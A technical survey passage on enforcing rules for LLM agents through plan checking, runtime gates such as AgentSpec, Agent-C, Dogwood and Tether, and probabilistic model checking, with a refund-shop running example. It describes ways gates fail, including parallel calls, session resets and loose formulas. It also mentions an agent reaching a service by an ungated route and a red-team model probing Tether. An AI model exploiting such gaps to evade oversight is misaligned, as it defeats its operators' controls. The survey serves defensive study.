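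Because the checker has the whole program, it can also prove liveness properties, which a gate can't enforce. For a computer security test, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules and one unsafe plan for each. One liveness rule required the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The comparison favours CaMeLoT by design, because the team chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express.

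One of the seven rules is weaker than its English description, which requires human approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network. The formula requires only that the program has already called `request_ir_approval`, and the team's example of a safe plan ignores the reply. If approval is refused, the agent disconnects the computer anyway unless the tool itself halts the program. The same formula for R2 would accept a plan that asks the manager, gets a "no" and refunds $500. A contract whose postcondition depends on the reply would catch this, and Nikolaou and colleagues suggest adding contracts for tools in future work.

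On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only at runtime, such as who has access to a file. The two systems agreed on whether to allow or block 59 of the 75 plans that did what the user asked. This comparison excludes 22 plans that failed to do so. CaMeLoT treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted, so it may reject safe plans. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards and can stop a plan that CaMeLoT accepted.

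### Plans that depend on what the agent finds

A check before the run can cover only the branches that the plan already contains. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data are, as when an agent sends someone a summary of the latest three emails. Working through a to-do list is data-dependent, because the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the messaging tasks.

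Suppose the shop's plan has one branch for a refund and another for a replacement. A checker can prove that R1 holds on both. If the email reports that the kettle caught fire, neither branch fits. The agent can hand the case to a person or write a new plan. A new plan needs a new check that starts from what the agent has already done. If the planning model read the email, the email may have influenced the new plan.

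FIDES offers a compromise when developers can list the possible answers in advance. The quarantined model reads the email but must answer with one item from a fixed list, such as "refund", "replacement" or "other". An attacker may be able to change which item the model picks but can't add a new one, so developers can prove that a rule holds on every branch. The proof doesn't show that the agent took the right branch, so a false complaint could still lead to a refund that obeys R1 to R3.

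The less developers can list in advance, the more often the agent has to replan. An agent that replans after every tool result in effect makes single-step plans, so checking each plan amounts to checking each tool call as the agent makes it.

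## Checking each action as the agent runs

When an agent replans after every result, developers have no complete plan to verify in advance. But before deployment, they can still prove that the gate checking each call blocks every call that would break a rule. Dantas and colleagues rate run-time checks as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although blocked calls can leave tasks unfinished.

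### Why a gate can bind any model

The argument is short and rests on four premises:

1. Every action with an outside effect passes through the gate. Security engineers call this *complete mediation*.
2. The gate's record of the run is accurate.
3. The gate allows a call only if the record, with that call added, still obeys the rule.
4. The rule is a safety property, and an empty record obeys it.

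At the start of a run nothing has happened, so the trace obeys the rule. Suppose it still does after some number of actions. If the gate blocks the next call, the trace doesn't change. If the gate allows the call, the longer trace also obeys the rule, by premise 3. The same reasoning applies to every later call. A safety property can fail only at a definite point in a trace, and this run has no such point, so the whole run obeys the rule.

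None of the premises is about the language model, so the conclusion holds even if the model is confused, newly updated or under an attacker's control. Developers can prove premise 3 before deployment because the gate is an ordinary program. Premise 1 depends on how engineers connect the system. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* recommends setting limits in AgentCore's gateway because every call passes through it. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, reached Railway by a route that had no gate.

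The gate doesn't have to store the whole trace. For R1, it can use the three-state automaton from the graph search. Before each call, the gate works out which state the call would lead to and blocks the call if that state is *broken*.

| Run | Event | State before | State it would lead to | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | `look_up_order` | waiting | waiting | Allow |
| Good | `verify_identity`, passed | waiting | checked | Allow |
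| Good | `issue_refund`, $60 | checked | checked | Allow |
| Bad | `look_up_order` | waiting | waiting | Allow |
| Bad | `issue_refund`, $60 | waiting | broken | Block |

After the gate blocks the refund, the automaton stays in *waiting*. The agent can then call `verify_identity`, and if the customer passes, the same refund will go through. The gate must wait for the tool's result before moving the automaton to *checked*, since a customer can fail the check.

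### What a gate cannot enforce by blocking

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a gate limited to watching one run and stopping it can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to agents.

Suppose the shop requires every approved refund to go out eventually. No finite trace breaks this rule, so the gate never detects a violation. Stopping the run wouldn't help either, because any pending refund would then never go out.

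The limit also excludes rules that compare several runs, such as a rule against revealing a customer's fraud flag through calls to `ask_manager`. A gate can't detect that leak because the trace doesn't show what the agent would have done for the same customer without the flag.

A gate can enforce more policies if it can cause some actions as well as suppress others. Hublet, Basin and Krstić study such enforcers in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, and note that an enforcer's abilities determine which policies it can enforce. The shop's gate could keep a list of approved refunds and send any unpaid ones when the agent tries to end the conversation. That would enforce the completion rule, provided the payment service works and the approval record includes the order and the amount.

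But the gate's own actions have to obey the other rules. If a manager approves a refund for a customer who never passes the identity check, the completion rule requires the payment and R1 forbids it. No gate can satisfy both, so the shop has to find this conflict before deployment. The simplest fix is to require payment only when the customer has passed the check.

The gate could also replace a forbidden call with a permitted one. If the agent tries to refund $500 without approval, the gate could call `ask_manager` instead, which moves the case forward. But a badly chosen replacement can be dangerous. The *AgentSpec* study, discussed below, tested automatically written rules for a self-driving car. One rule made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. This kept the car from hitting the obstacle, but the human-written rules made the car slow down, follow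 or overtake smoothly.

### Two refunds at the same moment

Agents can send several tool calls in parallel. Suppose the refund agent sends two `issue_refund` calls for the same $60 order, and the gate records each refund only after the shop has paid.

| Moment | First call | Second call | Refunds on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate finds no earlier refund and allows the call | | 0 |
| 2 | | The gate finds no earlier refund and allows the call | 0 |
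| 3 | The shop pays $60 | | 1 |
| 4 | | The shop pays $60 | 2 |

R3 is now violated, although the formula is right and the gate applied it correctly to the record both times. A proof that covers only one call at a time would not reveal the problem. The argument fails at premise 2 because the record at moment 2 omits a refund that the gate has already allowed.

The fix is to check and record in one indivisible operation. When the first call arrives, the gate locks the record for that order. It checks R3, writes "refund in progress" and only then releases the lock. The second call has to wait until the lock is released. The gate then finds a refund on record and blocks the second call. If the payment definitely fails, the gate can delete the entry so that the agent can try again. If the payment service doesn't reply, the gate should keep the entry until someone finds out whether the money went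 out.

The same error can occur with a spending cap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an example from AWS in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is zero at every check, so the agent transfers $6,000. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the gate denies the third.

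For a prerequisite such as R1, counting requests would be a mistake, because requesting an identity check doesn't mean the customer passed it. The gate therefore has to count a call toward a limit as soon as it allows the call, but treat a prerequisite as met only after a successful result. If an agent sends `verify_identity` and `issue_refund` in parallel, the gate will block the refund, but the agent can try again.

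### AgentSpec's triggers

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a gate whose rules each have a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. R2 could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    amount_above(100)
    !manager_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to call `issue_refund`, AgentSpec tests both conditions. If the amount is above $100 and no manager has approved it, the agent has to wait for a person to inspect the call. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a fixed action or tell the language model to reconsider. The conditions are Python functions, so they can test almost anything, including earlier events. But AgentSpec doesn't prove that they are correct, and an error in `manager_approved` would let large refunds through.

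Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. They report that the rules caught over 90% of the unsafe code, but by their own counts the rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run a program, or 79%. The higher figure seems to exclude two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the instructions asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

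In a simulated household, a robot without AgentSpec completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With AgentSpec it completed none, and the share of safe tasks it finished fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules also prevented every violation in eight self-driving scenarios. However, the rules were based on descriptions of the same risks used in the tests. The results show that the language can express many useful rules, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work against hazards that nobody has listed.

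OpenAI's o1 model also wrote some rules. Its household rules intercepted 95.56% of the hazardous cases in the test, but one rule, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The human-written version of that rule listed the objects the robot was allowed to pour onto.

### Agent-C's replacement calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which makes the language model try again when it proposes a forbidden call. Its rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the shop's records. For example, the agent can look up an order's details only after it has found the customer's account, and only if the order belongs to that account. This prevents a customer who has proved their identity from using the agent to open somebody else's order.

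Agent-C combines the trace, the proposed call and the rules into one formula. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether the run could still continue without breaking the rules. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the language model generates another.

With an open model, Agent-C can return to the point where the call began and make the same mistake less likely. Companies that host models such as GPT-5 don't give customers the access to token probabilities that this requires, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. If the model fails too many times, Agent-C adds a harmless error message to the record and lets the agent continue.

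The Agent-C paper proves that if a trace follows the rules, it still follows them after any call Agent-C returns. This is the main step of the gate argument. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, which two parallel refund calls could violate.

Agent-C also has rules about later events, such as one requiring the agent to close a file after opening it. Schneider's limit still applies to these rules. An open file can always be closed later, so the solver finds a permitted continuation and Agent-C does not block any action under this rule. If the model ends the run with the file still open, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error. The guarantee for complete runs covers only those that end without an error.

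The main test was τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer in 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Conformance measures how well the agent follows the policy, and utility is the share of tasks the agent finishes while following the policy.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
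| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

The conformance scores follow from the proof if the software works and the formal rules match the test's policy. The rise in utility is more informative, because a gate could reach 100% conformance by blocking every action. The rise suggests that agents often found an acceptable way to finish after Agent-C rejected their first choice.

Kamath and colleagues measured average conformance on open models at 38% without a gate, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. They wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves, so the gap may partly reflect those rules. But they also point to a difference in design, since AgentSpec's language cannot express properties of the tools' data.

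In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund even though the prompt contained the policy, whereas the agent with Agent-C refused and passed the case to a person. But the team's formula for this rule is looser than the English policy. It accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card" and doesn't check who owns the card, so an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card without breaking the formal rule, unless the refund tool itself prevented this.

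### Dogwood and temporal policies

AgentCore's gateway originally checked each request in isolation, using Cedar. In August 2026, AWS added *temporal policies*, which can also refer to earlier events. Developers write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. In simplified form, R1 could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
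  formerly within 1h Action::"verify_identity"::response {
    input.customer: context.input.customer,
    output.passed: true
  }
};
```

The rule permits a refund only if the same customer passed an identity check within the past hour. Other operators can require that a condition has held since an earlier event, or can count events and add up amounts. Like Cedar, Dogwood denies every request that no `permit` covers.

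AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the gateway keeps a separate history for each session and looks back at most 24 hours. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. Starting empty is safe for R1, because the agent has to check the customer's identity again, but unsafe for R3, because a customer could start a second conversation and receive a second refund. To prevent that, the shop would still need a "refunded" field in its order database.

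Changing the rules causes a similar problem. When an administrator adds or edits a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions so that the gateway doesn't apply new rules to an old history. The agent has to start a new session, and any refunds it has already paid are missing from the new history.

The gateway handles at most one authorization request per session at a time, according to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. This keeps two checks from overlapping, but the second check can still run before the first action finishes. One rule in the post requires human approval for trades of $25,000 or more and is meant to let each approval cover one trade. As written, it counts an approval as used only once a trade is complete. An agent that sends two $30,000 trades together could therefore have both allowed on one approval.

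AWS's documentation recommends waiting for the first result before sending a request that depends on it. That advice is reasonable for a programmer writing a fixed sequence, but in an agent the language model may choose when to send the calls. A gate that works only if the model waits does not constrain every possible model.

Other examples in the post have simpler mistakes. A $60,000 cap on trades adds up the cost field of price lookups instead of the value of the trades. Another rule, meant to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser, uses `unless` where it needs `when`, so it permits trading only if the adviser has not been in contact during the past 15 minutes. AWS lists the decision each example should produce, but reports no benchmark results for the examples.

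These are ordinary translation errors, and in plain Cedar a containment query could have found the reversed rule. But Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. A team that adds these conditions can enforce more rules but can't prove as much about them beforehand. The team can run a new policy in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them. The log should expose the reversed rule the first time the gateway would have denied a trade with an adviser present.

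Rules that must always hold may be better written in plain Cedar where possible. The shop can keep `forbid` rules for single requests separate from rules that need history, and run the analysis tools on the Cedar rules. A `forbid` overrides any temporal `permit`, so a proof that the Cedar rules deny some kind of request remains valid after the shop adds Dogwood rules.

### Tether's record of effects

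AgentSpec, Agent-C and Dogwood are easiest to use when each tool has a clear purpose. A coding agent often has a command line instead, and one command can run a program that reads files and sends data over the network. The gate may be unable to determine the command's effects from its text.

Tether, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and three other institutions, first runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. From these it infers simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

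Suppose a coding agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential file over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the file also copied its "sensitive" label. A single rule against uploading sensitive files works no matter how many times the agent copies a file before uploading it.

Dogwood has no such labels, so its rules have to describe each chain of copies. If there are *m* kinds of copying action and a chain has up to *k* steps, the number of patterns is:

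`m + m² + … + mᵏ`

Three kinds of copying action and up to four steps give 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies would match none of them. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the confidential one, but it would also block harmless files. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) instead uses a graph to record which events influenced which others, because a simple list of messages can't show how information moves between several agents.

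Tether's policy engine runs in Lean, so the same definitions serve for both the proofs and the running gate. The evidence for its parts varies:

| Part | Basis for relying on it |
|---|---|
| How the engine combines rules and updates labels | Machine-checked proof |
| Seven guarantees of the policy used in the tests | Machine-checked proof |
| Translation of system calls into actions | Random tests and simulated attacks |
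| Operating system, tracing software and network proxy | Assumed to work correctly |

Sistla and colleagues prove four general properties of the engine. Adding rules can't override an existing denial, and no other rule can bypass a policy marked as required. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the security record unchanged. The R1 automaton depended on this last property when it stayed in *waiting* after a block.

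The seven guarantees concern one policy with 24 rules. For example, if a run starts with no secret data in the agent's context, none ever enters it, and sensitive data never reaches an outside host. The proofs cover sequences of any length. Lean checks every step, so the proofs are no weaker for having been written with a language model's help.

However, the proofs only cover what happens after Tether has inferred the agent's actions. If Tether overlooks a copy, the label doesn't carry over to the new file, and the engine may follow its rules yet allow an upload that should have been blocked. To test the inference, the team generated random chains of file operations, carried out each step in different ways, and compared the inferred actions with the intended ones. The team also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get around the gate. The share of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero over three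 versions as the team fixed gaps such as overlooking hard links, which give one file several names.

The larger test replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model, and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the team gave a written version of Tether's policy to Auto Mode, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

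Tether's false-alarm rate may be higher on new tasks, because the team refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. The comparison also leaves out attacks through databases and background processes, which Tether can only block entirely or not at all, and attacks that write harmful code into a permitted file.

Some of the remaining false alarms occur because Tether tracks data flows cautiously. If an agent searches a whole disk for a word, the search program opens secret files along with ordinary ones. The system calls don't show which contents the program used, so Tether treats the secrets as read by the agent and blocks what follows. This accounted for 17 of the 74 harmless runs it blocked. Most of the others involved unrequested edits to protected files, which an organization might want to block anyway.

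Tracing also takes time. Sistla and colleagues report that their tracing program, strace, slowed the experiments, but they don't say by how much. They suggest replacing it with faster tracing inside the operating system's kernel. The proofs about the policy engine would still hold after that change, but the team would have to retest the translation from system calls to actions.

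## Computing the probability of a violation

A gate can enforce R1 to R3 in every run, but it can't check whether the agent has understood the customer. Suppose a customer has bought a kettle and a toaster, each for less than $100, and emails to say that one of them is broken. If the agent refunds the wrong one, it has still checked the customer's identity, stayed below the limit in R2 and refunded the order only once, so the gate won't block the refund. The shop therefore needs to know how often such errors will happen. Probabilistic model checking can calculate this from a model in which the steps have known probabilities.

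### The retry loop

The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to other states or back to itself. Suppose the agent reads the customer's email and tries to work out which order the customer means. With probability 0.95, it refunds the right order. With probability 0.049, it can't tell, so it asks the customer to explain and tries again. With probability 0.001, it refunds the wrong order.

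The shop wants the chance of ever refunding the wrong order to be at most 0.1%. In a version of temporal logic that includes probabilities, this rule is `P≤0.001 [F wrong]`. Let `p` be the chance of an eventual wrong refund just before an attempt. The agent can make the mistake on this attempt, or it can ask the customer to explain, which returns it to the same position with the same chance `p`:

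`p = 0.001 + 0.049p`

This gives `0.951p = 0.001`, so `p = 0.001/0.951`, or about 0.105%. The rule narrowly fails because the retries add to the 0.1% risk of the first attempt. If the agent passed every unclear case to a person instead of trying again, the chance of a violation would be exactly 0.1% and the rule would hold.

For a chain with many states, a model checker writes one equation per state and solves them together. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies a standard matrix version of this calculation to agents' chances of success, and the same method works for violations. If `Q` contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and `I` is the identity matrix, then `N = (I − Q)⁻¹` gives the expected number of visits to each unfinished state before the run ends. The chance of an eventual violation is the sum, over these states, of the expected visits times the chance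 of a violation on each visit. The retry loop has one unfinished state, which the agent visits 1/0.951 times on average, so its chance of a violation is 0.001 × 1/0.951, which is again 0.105%.

### Separating chance from an adversary

Some customers are dishonest. A customer with a broken kettle might word an email so that the agent refunds the more expensive toaster instead. Suppose that such emails change the probabilities of each attempt:

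| Customer's email | Right refund | Unclear, try again | Wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Hostile | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The shop can measure how the agent reacts to each kind of email, but a customer's decision to cheat is an open choice. A Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It is a Markov chain with added open choices, so here somebody chooses a row of the table before each attempt, and chance then determines the outcome. To find the worst case, the model checker takes the larger of the two risks:

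`p = max(0.001 + 0.049p, 0.05 + 0.05p)`

If the customer always sends hostile emails, `p = 0.05 + 0.05p`, so `p = 0.05/0.95`, or about 5.3%. This is the worst case, because switching to an ordinary email for one attempt would reduce the chance of a violation to about 0.4%. The best case is the earlier 0.105%, so the chance is between 0.105% and about 5.3% for any mixture of emails.

With a plain Markov chain, the shop would have to assume a fixed share of hostile emails. If it guessed 1%, the computed chance of a wrong refund would be about 0.16%. That might be a reasonable average over all customers, but it would be far too low for a customer who has found wording that works.

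A strategy is a rule for making the open choices. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) defines the worst case of a requirement as its least favourable probability over all the strategies considered. For an upper limit on violations, this is the highest probability of a violation, which model checkers write as `Pmax=? [F wrong]`. In the paper's example, an agent must reach each of its goals with probability at least 0.8 and avoid a moving obstacle with probability at least 0.7, but a payment system would need much stricter limits.

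Software can solve far larger problems than this one. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model checker Storm to analyse a children's board game with about 22,500 states. The players' decisions are open choices and the dice rolls are random. Storm computes that players who always make the best decision win about 63% of the time.

### ProbGuard's learned Markov chain

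Somebody has to estimate the probabilities for an agent, whereas the rules of a board game specify them. ProbGuard, first posted as Pro2Guard in 2025, learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to warn of violations before they happen.

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses the facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the recorded runs move from one state to another. In the example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on, robot in kitchen", so that move has a probability of about 17%.

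While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the current state and the chance of staying safe from there. If that chance is below a threshold (for example, 0.86 when the threshold is 0.9), ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to the language model's prompt. The model can ignore the warning, so a warning doesn't guarantee safe behavior even if the Markov chain is perfect.

ProbGuard's accuracy bound has the form "with 95% confidence, the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one". For the household tasks, Wang and Wei calculate that this bound requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs per chain, but they used 30. They say they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the chains. An error of 0.1 would also be far too large for the shop's rule, because a calculated risk of 0.1% could mean a true risk of 10%.

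The required number of runs can be so high because a small error in one transition probability can greatly change the final answer. Suppose an agent stays in the same state with probability 0.999, finishes safely with probability 0.0009 and breaks a rule with probability 0.0001. Its chance of eventually breaking the rule is 0.0001/0.001, or 10%. If the true probability of breaking the rule at each step is 0.0002, that chance rises to about 18%. Self-driving cars have this problem because they stay in the same abstract state for long periods. For these chains, Wang and Wei therefore used a weaker guarantee that needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

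They tested ProbGuard's warnings in a driving simulator, where the car used neural networks and hand-written rules but no language model. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Lowest acceptable chance of staying safe | Longest average warning in any scenario | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

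The 15.84-second warning comes from the best of seven scenarios. At the same threshold, the average warnings in three others were 0.77, 0.34 and 0.01 seconds. The last is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds ProbGuard took to calculate a risk in the simulator. The 38.66-second warning is not useful evidence of prediction, because at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run.

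The household tests did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini:

| ProbGuard's response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warning the model reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. Wang and Wei also report that the agent kept 80.4% of its original 59.38% task completion rate, so it finished about 48% of all tasks. Warning the model still worked better than stopping the agent at the lenient threshold, with about half as many unsafe runs and almost the same number of completed tasks.

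Each household task had its own chain, learned from runs of that task. This approach works better for a shop's agent that handles thousands of similar refunds than for a general assistant that receives a new kind of request every day.

### AgentGuard and the agent's own choices

ProbGuard's chain stays fixed after deployment. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model while the agent runs. AgentGuard records each tool call and its result, adjusts the estimated probabilities and regularly uses Storm to recalculate the answers. It can alert a person or trigger an automatic response if a value crosses a limit.

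Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. Its states include "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". AgentGuard might estimate from the recorded steps that, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Storm could then calculate the chance of a successful fix and the expected number of steps, which might show that the agent is stuck in a loop.

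AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, in which the agent's tool calls are choices without assigned probabilities and their results are random. It predicts success by computing the maximum probability of a fix, and how long the agent will take by computing the minimum expected number of steps. Both values assume that the agent always makes the best available choice. If the agent keeps choosing useless searches, its maximum chance of success could be high even though it has almost no chance of succeeding. To predict what the agent will probably do, AgentGuard would need to treat the 75% and 25% as probabilities too, making the model a Markov chain. A cautious limit would instead use the minimum chance of success and the maximum number of steps.

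Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and reports no measured improvement in safety. Developers have to define the states by hand, and the method can't prove anything about paths the agent has not taken. Live updating would help the shop notice a gradual rise in unclear emails, but it is much less useful for a rare, irreversible mistake, since the estimated probability may rise only after the money has gone.

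### Asking the language model in every state

In a small enough environment, software can query the agent in every reachable state instead of estimating its choices from recorded runs. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, start with a known Markov decision process. Their software describes the initial state in English and prompts a language model for an action. It adds every state that could follow that action and repeats the process for each new state until it finds no more. Because each state now has one chosen action, the result is a Markov chain, and Storm can calculate the exact probability of a violation.

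One test used a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes. The agent moved in the direction it chose about a third of the time and otherwise slipped sideways. Four of the five small language models had a probability of 0.96 to 0.98 of falling into a hole, compared with 0.18 for a neural network trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had no chance of falling in, but it could never finish the task because it could reach only four squares and the shortest route to the goal covers seven.

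The calculation is exact only under strict conditions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, and they gave it no memory of earlier steps. A refund agent reads the whole conversation before each action, so every different conversation is a separate state. If a customer could send any of 100 messages at each of ten turns, there would be 100¹⁰ conversations to check. Among the small tests, the largest completed check covered only 691 states, and another ran out of time after five hours.

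A Markov chain can also represent the model's random choices, with one state for each piece of text written so far. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) describes LLMChecker, which builds such a chain for a single prompt, up to a fixed output length. To keep the chain manageable, LLMChecker follows only the most likely tokens at each step. If these carry 99% of the probability at each step, the chain could omit outputs with a combined probability of up to 63% after 100 tokens, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A calculated violation probability of zero would then mean only that no violation occurs in the outputs LLMChecker explored.

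### States that leave out history

In a Markov chain, the probability of each next step depends only on the current state, so the retry loop uses the same probabilities for a customer's fourth email as for the first. In practice, an unclear first email may mean the case is confusing. Suppose on every later attempt, the agent refunds the right order with probability 0.93, needs another explanation with probability 0.05 and refunds the wrong order with probability 0.02.

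After one unclear email, the chance of an eventual wrong refund is then 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1%. From the start of the conversation, it is 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.021, or about 0.2%. If the shop puts all attempts into one state and estimates the probabilities from many complete conversations, it will also get 0.2% for the start of the conversation. But the chain will give the same 0.2% after an unclear email, which is about a tenth of the correct value.

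The overall figure is right because a chain learned by plain counting from complete runs reproduces the share of runs that ended in a violation. The shop could have calculated that share without a Markov chain. A chain is more useful for predicting what will happen partway through a run, as ProbGuard does, or for estimating the effect of a change, such as allowing only one attempt. Both kinds of prediction can be wrong if the chain leaves out history. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their accuracy bounds do not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

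The shop can fix this example by separating first attempts from later ones, but only if it notices the problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes TraceToChain, a program that tests for it in two ways. One test compares how long the chain and the recorded runs take to succeed. The other checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. On 15 sets of artificial runs with a two-step memory, the timing test detected no problem, while the memory test rejected the simple chain every time. The memory test might still miss an effect from ten steps earlier. TraceToChain has been validated only on controlled data, and the paper leaves raw runs from agent benchmarks for future work.

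Other recent systems try to learn better states automatically. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group raw events into categories, then separates states according to what tends to happen next. Two moments that look alike can become different states if different events tend to follow them, provided the data contains enough examples of both. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact state machines that record which event directly follows which, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. These machines are easy to inspect, but on their own they don't record whether an identity check took place several steps before a refund request.

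### Violations missing from the records

Suppose the shop records 1,000 attempts to identify an order, of which 950 lead to the right refund, 50 are unclear and none leads to a wrong refund. The probability of a wrong refund estimated from these counts alone is zero, so the model checker would report that a wrong refund can never happen.

ProbGuard and TraceToChain avoid this by adding one to the count of each possible transition, a method called Laplace smoothing. The counts become 951, 51 and 1, which gives a 1/952 chance of an eventual wrong refund, or about 0.105%. This is almost the same as for the original loop, in which the agent did make mistakes, but here the whole figure comes from the added count. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 would give about 0.01%, well within the 0.1% limit. Smoothing prevents a misleading zero, but it can't establish whether the risk of an event nobody has observed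 meets a strict limit.

Smoothing also can't add a state that the expert left out. If the shop's model has no state for an agent that finds a stray access token, as the PocketOS agent did, no amount of counting will give that event a probability.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The shop can represent its uncertainty by giving each transition a range of probabilities. Suppose the statistics support a probability between 0.0005 and 0.003 for a wrong refund on each attempt, with the probability of an unclear email still 0.049. Dividing both ends by 0.951 gives a chance of an eventual wrong refund between 0.053% and 0.315%. If the range is correct, the shop can prove that the chance is below 0.5%, but it can't tell whether the chance is below 0.1%.

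Small ranges can have large effects when a process has many steps. In the board game, each side of the die has a probability of 1/6. When Volk and colleagues let each probability vary between 5/36 and 7/36, the players' best chance of winning went from exactly 63% to anywhere between 43% and 80%. For a safety rule, the worst case matters, so the checker calculates as if an adversary had picked the worst values within the ranges.

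*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends this approach to a broad class of temporal rules and derives guarantees for ranges learned from samples. Ranges that include zero make the task harder, because the adversary can then decide whether a transition exists. Such a range is natural for a violation that has never occurred in the records but might be possible.

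Ranges account for sampling error, but they don't correct for states or history missing from the model, and they don't by themselves show whether two failures tend to happen together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on a file. If the tool has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both runs fail is also 10%, because a name missed the first time will be missed again. Treating the runs as independent would give 1%.

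The method calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation, which holds however the failures are related. Suppose an agent redacts one file, combines it with another and sends the result to an outside company. The first file contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. But redaction might fail only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not. The chance of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%, which is the upper limit. A gate that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would allow this action if the risk were calculated assuming independence, but block it if the upper limit were used.

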